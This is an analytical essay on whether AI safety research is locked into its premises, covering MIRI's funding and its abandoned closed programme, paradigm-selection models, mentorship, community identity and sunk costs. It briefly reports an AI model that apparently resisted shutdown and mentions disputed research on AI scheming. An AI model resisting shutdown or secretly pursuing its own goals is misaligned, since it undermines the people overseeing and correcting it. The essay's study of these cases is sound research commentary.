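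Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, which few people had the right background to make. It wanted more people with more varied views to work on the problem, and MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on the difficulty of giving AI the right values, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review. Finally, MIRI had recently announced a second agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out better.

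The funder expected to renew the grant the next year, but warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing it two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To pass, MIRI would probably need a clearer argument for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

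### Four grants

| Date | Amount | Period | Main reason published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about the research, outweighed by uncertainty, diversity and past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very favourable outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's combined judgement |
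| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's combined judgement |

The first renewal came sooner than Open Philanthropy had planned, and was much larger. In explaining it, Open Philanthropy gave most weight to the opinion of an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was very positive about logical induction. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had now made several other grants in AI safety.

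One favourable review is modest evidence, particularly if a funder has been looking for someone who could see the point of the work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after weighing its advisors' views, and argued only that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. An enthusiastic expert helps support that claim, because it requires only some chance of a very large payoff. This argument differs from the one Karnofsky rejected in 2012, which was meant to work even for a tiny chance. But Open Philanthropy gave no figure, and a 1 percent chance would justify a very different budget from a 20 percent chance.

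After 2017, Open Philanthropy published much less of its reasoning. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount. It explained the $7.7 million grant in 2020 in nearly the same words. It mentioned neither the deeper reassessment it had planned nor any new review of the research. The four grants total $14.6 million, and 71 percent of that came from the 2019 and 2020 grants.

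The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors who knew the grantees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material from the grantees, discussed it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals. It was trying this method because it had struggled to decide how much to give each organisation.

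Averaging committee members' votes makes it hard to cut off an agenda completely. If three of five members would give a grantee $5 million and the other two, having spotted a fatal flaw, would give nothing, the grantee receives $3 million. It gets nothing only if all five vote for nothing. This protects unusual projects from one hostile judge, but it also protects failing ones, and the committee doesn't have to agree on a reason for its decision.

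In April 2020, MIRI announced its largest grant to date. It calculated that the new money and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, nearly three times the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. This would cover roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021.

### Research that outsiders could not see

By then, MIRI's leaders were most excited about a programme they had begun in 2017, which was different from the one Open Philanthropy had reviewed. *2018 Update*, by MIRI's executive director Nate Soares, described the new programme's aims but not its technical details (Soares, 2018). Today's AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted to find a different, equally general foundation for AI that would produce systems people could understand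 and direct. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, so the programme needed engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI also continued to work on agent foundations and to publish some of that work.

The two programmes used different methods but shared the premise that researchers did not yet understand concepts such as optimisation well enough to make advanced AI safe, and that AI built on the principles of current systems would be too opaque to fix. Soares called the aim of both "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He warned applicants that if logical induction did not excite them, the new work probably would not either. In Lakatos's terms, MIRI had kept this premise as its hard core while replacing much of the protective belt around it.

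MIRI's hiring supports the identity account. Soares wrote that MIRI had once required an "extremely close fit" in research taste and could now relax this somewhat, but still wanted people who were fairly close. He observed that many people found MIRI's outlook strange at first, and that some came round after months or years of exposure to it. The hiring policy would select the same people whether they came round because the outlook was correct, in which case the policy was efficient, or because everyone around them believed it. Hiring was also slow. MIRI had aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser.

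Donors also had reason to associate MIRI with its method. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, described MIRI as focusing on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. One reason was that MIRI could not tell in advance whether a better theory of optimisation would help only people who wanted to make AI safe or would also help others build more powerful systems. Researchers had reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry about this. Soares also believed that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that staff would make faster progress if they did not have to justify their intuitions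 to a wide audience.

He acknowledged that MIRI would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to attract researchers, and give donors less basis for judging its work. He expected it to suffer most of these disadvantages in full, but said it could now accept them, partly because money was less of a constraint than before. A larger and more secure income thus made it easier for MIRI to do without outside criticism.

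The policy also blocked the kind of evidence that had most helped MIRI. Open Philanthropy had increased its support in 2017 because an outside expert admired a result that MIRI had made public. Outside experts could judge the closed programme only if MIRI chose to show them the work. Open Philanthropy did not say whether its committee had seen any of it.

Even insiders had little to measure, and Soares acknowledged that they had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. This made progress harder to check than it would be for a program that sorts photographs of cats, because researchers can feel less confused and be mistaken. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of predicting progress in several areas, but the predictions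 covered only the open problems of agent foundations. Outsiders had only general statements about the closed programme, such as Soares's remark in 2018 that none of those involved expected the research to "die soon".

### The end of the closed programme

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the closed research but disappointment with its concrete results. It announced the $7.7 million grant in April 2020. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) told its supporters that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

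Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main focus. They were moving too slowly given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and some moved on to different experiments. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to offer donors first.

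The announcement was about the closed programme. In the same update, MIRI presented new public work in the agent foundations tradition, including Garrabrant's mathematical framework for describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true. MIRI never made an equally clear announcement about the work reviewed in 2016, which continued on a smaller scale.

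MIRI's funding probably made it easier to stop. Open Philanthropy had given its 2017, 2019 and 2020 grants for general support, so MIRI did not have to complete a particular project to keep them. MIRI could equally have spent the money on two more years of the closed programme. An organisation funded only for a named agenda would have had to choose between continuing it and losing its income.

### The turn to policy

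MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 changed direction again. Bourgon set out the new strategy in 2024. MIRI would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain its views to a broad audience. It would still do research, but as a lower priority. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than they had expected.

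Bourgon also invoked the advice to "keep your identity small" and wrote that MIRI should drop any stereotypical MIRI belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. He listed the organisation's earlier changes of strategy, including the reversal of its founders' original aim. An organisation that describes its history as a series of corrections can present the next one as normal.

The people and money were harder to change. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research would remain MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus. A supporter wondered in the discussion whether people hired for their technical knowledge could move to policy and outreach, which might need quite different skills. During 2024, MIRI recruited and trained new staff for communications and policy research rather than relying only on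 existing staff.

At the end of 2024 MIRI also wrote that it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would support the new work. It thought the new strategy might attract more money because the case for it was simpler, but it had no recent evidence, having not held a fundraiser since 2019. Its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years, so it could wait to find out. A year later it launched a fundraiser to raise $6 million, still unsure how many past donors would contribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported its research in 2020, offered to match the first $1.6 million.

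During that fundraiser, prospective donors asked what the earlier money had achieved. An employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team's work a "slam dunk" for its time because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also described an ambitious research push that had produced essentially nothing as "absolutely the right bet". This push was probably the closed programme, although the employee dated it to 2020 and 2021. One donor had asked how MIRI could tell that its successes had met valuable goals, but the answer included no measure. Influence on how people discuss agency is also a lower standard than MIRI once set itself. By Bourgon's account, neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much progress compared with what safety required.

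### Lock-in, a long shot or a candid exit

The case that MIRI was locked in is fairly weak for its methods but looks stronger for its premise. Its leaders knew about the criticisms of agent foundations, moved their main effort to another programme within about a year of the review, and dropped that programme about three years later. But from 2013 to 2020 MIRI's main programmes all assumed that safety required a new theory, and it hired people who found that idea natural. Its leaders sincerely believed that the alternatives were worse, however, and if they were right, keeping the premise was reasonable.

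Open Philanthropy is the better candidate for lock-in. It had commissioned the unfavourable evidence itself and said what would have to change. It then increased its support almost ninefold, from $500,000 a year to $4.38 million, while its published explanations became shorter and the research became harder to inspect. MIRI had also admitted to disappointing results before the largest grant. This circumstantial evidence suggests lock-in, though the committee may have had good reasons that it did not publish.

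Open Philanthropy may also have been making a sensible bet on a long shot. In 2018 Soares counted only three other dedicated teams working on technical alignment: one at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dropping MIRI would have removed a large part of the field's variety. The failure of the closed programme does not show that the bet was bad, since most long shots fail. This defence works well for the grants of 2016 and 2017, when Open Philanthropy explained what it had learned and why it still saw a chance of success. For the later grants, outsiders have to trust its judgement of the odds.

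MIRI was unusually candid about its exit. Its leaders announced the failure within a year of receiving its largest grant, even though the research was secret and few outsiders could have contradicted a more cheerful report. But they gave no technical account of what had gone wrong, so another researcher with a similar idea could not use the attempt to judge whether it was worth trying again.

In its December 2020 update, MIRI wrote that losing confidence in its own research had not made it any less pessimistic about the alternatives. This is consistent, because a failed attempt at a hard problem does not make other attempts more promising, and MIRI's mistake had been too much optimism. But its leaders had just misjudged a programme they knew well, which is a reason for them to be less certain about programmes they knew only from outside.

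Since 2023 this pessimism has become the basis of MIRI's work. Its argument for an international halt depends on the claim that nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The claim may well be true. But MIRI now hires people to spread it and asks donors to fund that work, so it would have a lot to lose by agreeing with researchers who believed they had found a solution.

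## Mentors, training programmes and community membership

MIRI hired people who already found its outlook natural, but it was only one small organisation. Across AI safety, a newcomer's career depends on a series of choices by senior people. A mentor picks her for a training programme, an employer hires her, and a few years later she may be picking newcomers herself. If senior people tend to prefer juniors who share their views (homophily), a premise can spread through a whole field without any organisation committing to it.

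### How a worse theory can win

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) worked out when homophily, the tendency to favour people like oneself, lets a worse theory defeat a better one. In their model, a science has two rival paradigms, and nobody knows which describes the world better. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a tenured scientist picked at random judges her research. If she passes, she trains students of her own; otherwise, she leaves academia.

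Suppose evaluators are unbiased. Students of the better paradigm do better research on average, but luck and talent also affect research quality, so evaluators sometimes reject candidates from the better paradigm and accept candidates from the worse one. Akerlof and Michaillat call the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a worse-paradigm candidate the power of the science. The term comes from statistics, where power is the probability that a study detects a real difference. Without bias, the better paradigm always wins eventually because more of its students get tenure, although low power delays this.

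The model can also include a bias ε, a number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.2, evaluators from the better paradigm are 20 percent less likely than unbiased ones to reject their own side's candidates, and 20 percent less likely to accept the other side's. Evaluators from the worse paradigm are 20 percent more likely to reject the better side's candidates and 20 percent more likely to accept their own.

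Both sides are equally biased, but the larger side does most of the evaluating, so the bias favours whichever paradigm is already popular. The better paradigm is certain to win only if

1 − β ≥ α + ε / (1 + ε)

When power is lower than that, the outcome depends on how many tenured scientists hold the better paradigm at the start. The worse paradigm takes over if their share is below

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − (α + β)) / (α + β) × 1/ε]

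In a hypothetical case, unbiased evaluators would reject 40 percent of better-paradigm candidates and 50 percent of worse-paradigm ones, so α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and power is 0.5. With a bias of 0.2, the better paradigm would need power of at least 0.4 + 0.2/1.2, or 0.567, to be sure of winning. Power is below this threshold, and σ* is ½ × [1 − (0.1/0.9)/0.2], or 0.22.

| Share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm | Better-paradigm candidates who pass | Worse-paradigm candidates who pass |
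|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| 22% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 66.4% | 42.0% |

If the better paradigm starts with 10 percent of the tenured scientists, its candidates fail more often than their rivals, so its share falls and its next candidates do even worse. It would win if it started with 30 percent.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle in the same jar. They expected the species better suited to the jar to win every time, but sometimes the other one did. Beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so the more numerous species could win even if it was less suited to the jar. *Beetles*, an earlier version of Akerlof and Michaillat's paper, applies the same reasoning to promotion inside organisations, where people with the wrong view can take over the top positions.

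A small improvement in testing can reverse the better paradigm's decline. In the example, where its share has fallen to 10 percent, it starts to grow again once power rises from 0.5 to just above 0.538. Halving the bias would also be enough. But if evaluators can hardly distinguish good candidates from bad ones, σ* approaches one half, and the better paradigm wins only if it starts with a majority. Once a paradigm has no tenured scientists left, nobody teaches it, so no improvement in testing can bring it back.

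Akerlof and Michaillat also found that the worse paradigm could win even if a committee made the decision, the better side was more biased, or the better side trained more students.

Good evidence does not help if the people who decide on promotion ignore it. For much of the twentieth century, American surgeons treated breast cancer with a debilitating operation, the radical mastectomy. In 1961 George Crile published figures indicating that patients lived no longer after it than after much smaller operations. Seven years later, radical mastectomy still accounted for 86 percent of surgical treatments for breast cancer. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute the delay partly to how surgeons qualified. Trainees had to show that they could perform the operation, so Crile's evidence did not affect whether they could join the profession.

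### How newcomers enter AI safety

AI safety has few tenured posts, but Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that their model could also describe hiring and grants. Training programmes are a natural place to apply it. One of the best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which connects early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The same article reports that a tight circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, funds many such programmes. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

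These programmes can change the composition of the field quickly. Fellowships may train about 2,000 people in 2026. If a quarter of them stayed, and nobody else joined or left, they would make up almost a third of the field. Tenure changes a field much more slowly. In the numerical example, if each senior scientist brought forward one candidate a year, the better paradigm's share would take about 14 years to fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. With three candidates a year, it would take less than five years.

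A fellow has only a few months, so it makes sense for her to take a problem her mentor has already thought about. Her first paper then builds on the mentor's work and methods. The mentor is the obvious person to write her reference, and the employers best able to judge her paper are those working on the same agenda. She may end up specialising in that agenda even if everyone involved is open-minded about other agendas.

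Short programmes may also favour some agendas for reasons unrelated to their promise. *The natural selection of bad science* describes how, in science generally, traditions that do well in the competition for jobs and journal space can crowd out the alternatives even when researchers are doing their best. An agenda with many small, well-defined projects can take more fellows, who will publish sooner. In the example above, when each paradigm has half the senior scientists, 60 percent of the better paradigm's candidates pass, compared with 50 percent of the worse paradigm's. If the worse paradigm trained 25 percent more candidates, it would grow faster despite its lower pass rate.

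Student demand can also draw mentors into a field. Transformer reports that demand for advisers has pushed some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A topic that is popular with students can therefore attract more mentors, who then have a reason to recruit more students.

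A mentor-led programme gives minority agendas some protection, because mentors can choose trainees for their own agendas. Akerlof and Michaillat instead assume that a random senior scientist judges each candidate. If every candidate in their numerical example faced only evaluators from her own side, 68 percent of better-paradigm candidates and 60 percent of worse-paradigm ones would pass, whatever each side's initial share, so the better paradigm would grow even from a tiny base. The protection is incomplete because the programme decides who can be a mentor. Fellows who finish will also need jobs or grants, and people from the largest agendas are likely to judge their applications.

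Rejected candidates disappear from the model, but people rejected by a safety programme can apply to another, join a university or publish their ideas on a forum. AI safety also has many more than two agendas, and some complement each other.

Power probably varies a lot between agendas. It should be higher in interpretability, where researchers can test their methods on existing networks, than in agent foundations. If MIRI was right that its 2016 reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, σ* for such a review would be one half.

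The model shows that selection could preserve a bad premise even with modest bias. Because nobody has measured α, β or ε in AI safety, the model is not evidence that this has happened there.

### When a mentor changes direction

Akerlof and Michaillat also assume that senior scientists never change their minds, but in AI safety some do. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers through MATS. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer expected researchers to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He had gone from giving interpretability a low chance of enormous success to giving it a high chance of moderate success, as one safeguard among several. He also thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though it still needed people.

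Mentors pass on such a change through the projects they suggest and the methods they praise. Nanda told Wiblin that he had wanted his team to investigate an AI model that had apparently resisted being shut down, because he suspected the danger might be real. A colleague began by reading the model's written reasoning, in which it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the team changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared. They stopped there, without using advanced interpretability techniques. Newcomers who train with that team will learn that they should try the simplest method first and that they don't need to look inside a network to explain its behaviour.

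A mentor's influence can help remove a premise as well as spread it. If a mentor has 40 former trainees who each have trainees of their own, the mentor's change of mind could reach many of the researchers working on an agenda within a few years, whether the reason for it was good or bad. The number of researchers who have changed direction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of them judged the evidence for themselves, because 40 trainees who follow their mentor add little to what the mentor already knew.

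Some trainees will not follow a mentor who changes direction. By then, a former fellow may have a job, a grant and several papers that depend on the old premise, and may have more to lose than the mentor.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that senior scientists rarely change their minds, and that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences.

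Among 12,935 elite scientists, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then used an algorithm that groups papers by subject, ignoring citations and co-authorship, to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which the 452 had recently worked. For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died. If publication trends in the two groups matched before a death and diverged afterwards, the death was a plausible cause of the divergence.

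Azoulay and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison group, the dead scientists' former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more. The estimated 5.2 percent rise in total output was too imprecise to rule out no change. Non-collaborators' output of papers that ended up in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent. Most of the extra papers came from people who had not been very active in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

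Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, not that the stars had used their power to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only another three had edited journals. The increase was about 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations and 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, for the rest.

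If AI safety works in the same way, the effect will be hard to detect by looking for unfair rejections, because an established machine learning researcher who believes that a famous mentor has chosen the wrong approach may just work on something else. A dominant funder's effect would be hard to detect for the same reason.

A star's influence could also outlast her. Fewer newcomers seemed to enter a subfield when her collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of its funding, and when the subfield was more tightly knit. These comparisons are only suggestive, since many of the differences were not statistically significant and other features of the subfields could explain them.

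The results do not show that the stars were wrong or that science as a whole gained from their absence. The newcomers generally did not overturn the subfield's accepted ideas, and they did not publish more overall, because their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In the abstract of a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They did not repeat this conclusion in the published article, where they called the implications for social welfare ambiguous and warned against applying the findings to other kinds of science.

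AI safety differs from the life sciences in ways that could affect how easily outsiders enter the field. The article suggests that insiders may be more likely to succeed a star where research requires expensive equipment, and some safety research requires a lot of computing power or access to a company's unreleased models. But many AI safety agendas are only a few years old, so their leaders have had less time to build the reputations and networks that seem to deter outsiders.

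### Community identity

The closest study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, published in *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) have merged into a single "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions.

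In the typical career they describe, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in her spare time. By then, her friends, her career plan and much of her reading come from the same network. To question that network's assumptions, she has to go against the advice of most of the people she trusts.

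In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the most influential approach to studying existential risk rested on an unrepresentative moral worldview, and they called for a more diverse field.

A common culture would not by itself amount to lock-in. Many sciences have their own forums, conferences and prizes, and members of this community disagree fiercely about which agendas are worth pursuing. Ahmed and colleagues described how the community develops and spreads its ideas, but that doesn't establish whether it keeps bad ones.

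Membership may matter more for which evidence people take seriously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition. AI ethics researchers, for example, also try to reduce harm from AI. But Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls how Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, learned that the two communities "despise each other". Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. A safety researcher who regards ethics researchers as opponents may never read their criticism of the premise of her work, or may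 discount it when she does.

Similar barriers separate safety researchers from other academics. According to Transformer, some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. The Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers discuss their work, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say working professionally on alignment is not enough to qualify. The rule keeps out weak posts, but it also makes it easier for members to exclude people whose assumptions they find strange.

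A small group can also mistake agreement among its members for confirmation. Transformer quotes researchers who examined claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. They noted that most papers making such claims came from a small, overlapping set of authors in one tight-knit community. They feared a repeat of the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped apes could learn language read too much into the animals' behaviour. They took the danger of scheming seriously and asked for more rigorous tests. If the same few people design the experiments, interpret the results and review each other's drafts, five papers may provide little more evidence than one.

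People can identify with AI safety without identifying with a particular agenda. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now see themselves only as people working on AI safety. Someone with that identity can move from interpretability to another agenda and keep her friends, forums and sense of purpose. She would find it much harder to conclude that advanced AI poses little danger. Community identity may therefore do more to preserve the field's general assumptions about risk than to preserve any one agenda.

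### Shared assumptions and internal criticism

A small field also has good reasons to share assumptions. People who agree on the problem do not have to argue in every paper that it exists. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that controlling who enters a new field may help it make cumulative progress, and that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks. For years, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject, so alignment researchers would have had few colleagues if they had insisted on working with sceptics.

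Familiarity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when recruiting for a new team, he found it "so much easier" to consider people he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But a recruiter who saves time by considering people he knows will mostly hear from people who have already absorbed the community's views, even if he doesn't prefer such candidates.

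The community also publishes sharp criticism of itself, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to suppress dissent. Karnofsky's 2012 attack on MIRI's premise appeared on LessWrong, a forum used by many of MIRI's supporters. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, used the same forum to criticise safety researchers for avoiding mainstream academic venues. Asked why they did so, some had told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what big mistakes the community had made, and told them to give their own views rather than defer to others.

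The people who select newcomers determine whether such criticism changes anything. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that the death rate among pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness was 76 percent higher than among those bled later. An American medical journal praised the work as one of the most important of the century. Yet, as Akerlof and Michaillat recount, doctors kept using the treatment because young physicians qualified by showing that they could carry out existing practice. In 1942 a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients. A critical post that everyone in AI safety admires could have as little effect if mentors keep choosing the same kinds of trainees and employers keep rewarding the same kinds of papers.

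## Sunk costs and the price of changing direction

A researcher who entered AI safety through one agenda may come to doubt it ten years later. She might stay because she cannot bear to have wasted those ten years, or because she would need several more to become equally good at something else. Only the second is a good reason. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason she has, since she keeps working on the agenda either way.

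### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is time, money or reputation that a researcher has already spent and cannot recover. She has lost it whether or not she changes agendas, so it should not affect her decision. Letting it do so is the sunk-cost error. A switching cost is the skill, output or standing she would lose by moving to another agenda. She can avoid that loss by staying, so it is rational to take it into account.

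The general rule, given in Northcraft (1986), is to continue or abandon a project according to the return on future spending. This can justify finishing a project that should never have been started. Suppose a team has spent $9 million on a research tool, can finish it for another $1 million, and expects it to be worth $2 million. Finishing it is worthwhile, even though the tool will never repay its full $10 million cost. So when some of MIRI's staff tried to rescue parts of its failed closed programme, they were not necessarily making the sunk-cost error.

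Suppose a researcher's present agenda has a 2 percent chance of producing a result worth 100 units, so staying is worth 2 units. A rival agenda has a 4 percent chance of producing an equally valuable result, so moving to it is worth 4 units minus her switching costs.

| Cost of switching | Value of staying | Value of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 3 | Move |
| 2.5 units | 2 | 1.5 | Stay |

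She breaks even if the switching cost is 2 units. The years she has spent matter only because they made her good at her current work, and the 2 percent already reflects that skill.

If her switching cost is 2.5, a funder who wants the best results should not press her to move. But the funder may be able to start a fresh team on the rival agenda, with members who have no old skills to lose. That team would be worth 4 units, so the funder should back it even though the researcher is right to stay where she is. (This assumes that the new team would be equally able and no more expensive.)

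### How sensible choices can lock in a field

Suppose that fifty established researchers each face a switching cost of 2.5, so all fifty should stay with the old agenda. A student who has not yet specialised should choose the rival agenda, which is worth 4 units to her rather than 2. But if those fifty are the only mentors available, she learns the old agenda's methods, and five years later she too has a switching cost of 2.5 and should stay. The whole field can therefore remain on the less promising agenda without anyone making the sunk-cost error.

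Lost standing hurts only the researcher, so the best choice for her may not be the best one for the field. Suppose that 1 of the 2.5 units she would lose by moving is output and the other 1.5 is standing. The field would get 3 units from her if she moved, instead of 2 if she stayed, but she would still be worse off.

The length of a grant can also affect whether a researcher should move. If the odds in the example describe three years of work, a researcher with three years' funding and a switching cost of 2.5 units should stay. With six years' funding and the same odds in the second three years, she would get 5.5 units from moving and 4 from staying, because she incurs the switching cost only once. A funder who renews grants for short periods may therefore discourage moves it wants researchers to make.

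### Experiments on escalation

People may also stay when they should not. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because one is responsible for choosing it. In the classic experiment, Staw (1976, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*) had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. Five years later in the scenario, the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and the students had another $20 million to divide between the two lines. They gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

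Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran only the condition in which students were responsible for a failure, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and the rest gave the two divisions similar amounts. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a Polish translation of Staw's text and analysed 365 people's answers. Participants gave more to a chosen line that had recovered than to one that had not, and who had chosen the line made no detectable difference. The most important comparison, among people whose line had failed, used only about half the sample, so it could have missed a modest effect.

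In their replication, Białek and colleagues also left out the short justification that Staw's students had to write for their first choice, because writing it might improve people's memory of the details. Researchers regularly justify their choice of agenda in grant applications and forum posts, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

Two other replications had less clear results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the results of a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may well matter in some settings, but its effect is not reliable enough to assume in any particular case.

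There is stronger evidence that people respond to sunk costs, whoever incurred them. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar could not detect either. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the money to finish the project. Other students were asked whether they would spend their last $1 million on starting such a plane, despite the same competing plane, and only 10 of 60 would have done so.

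The wish to finish a nearly complete project may explain part of that difference. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, note that some researchers think studies have often confused this wish with the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. They sold season tickets to 60 people, randomly assigning each buyer to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discounted groups. The difference disappeared over the last five plays. But the final sample was only 54 people, and a $2 discount had as much effect as a $7 one, which is odd if people were responding to the size of the sunk cost.

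In another version of the aircraft story, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 percent among students whose company had already invested and 34 percent among those whose company had not. This makes lock-in harder to diagnose, because researchers usually defend an agenda by citing its expected value, and their past investment may inflate that estimate. If the researcher in the invented example overestimated her chances in the same proportion, she would value her present agenda at 2.4 units instead of 2. She would still move if switching lost her 1 unit, because moving would be worth 3, but she would stay if it lost her 1.8, because moving would be worth only 2.2. An error of this size changes only close decisions, but an agenda's prospects are so hard to estimate that many decisions may be close.

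Arkes and Blumer thought people persist mainly because they do not want to appear wasteful. They asked students whether a printing company should pay $10,000 for a bankrupt competitor's press, which was 50 percent faster than its own and cost half as much to run. 77 percent said yes when the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53 percent did when it had just spent the money on a press of its own. A research group that has recently built an expensive tool may be similarly reluctant to adopt a cheap alternative that does the same job better.

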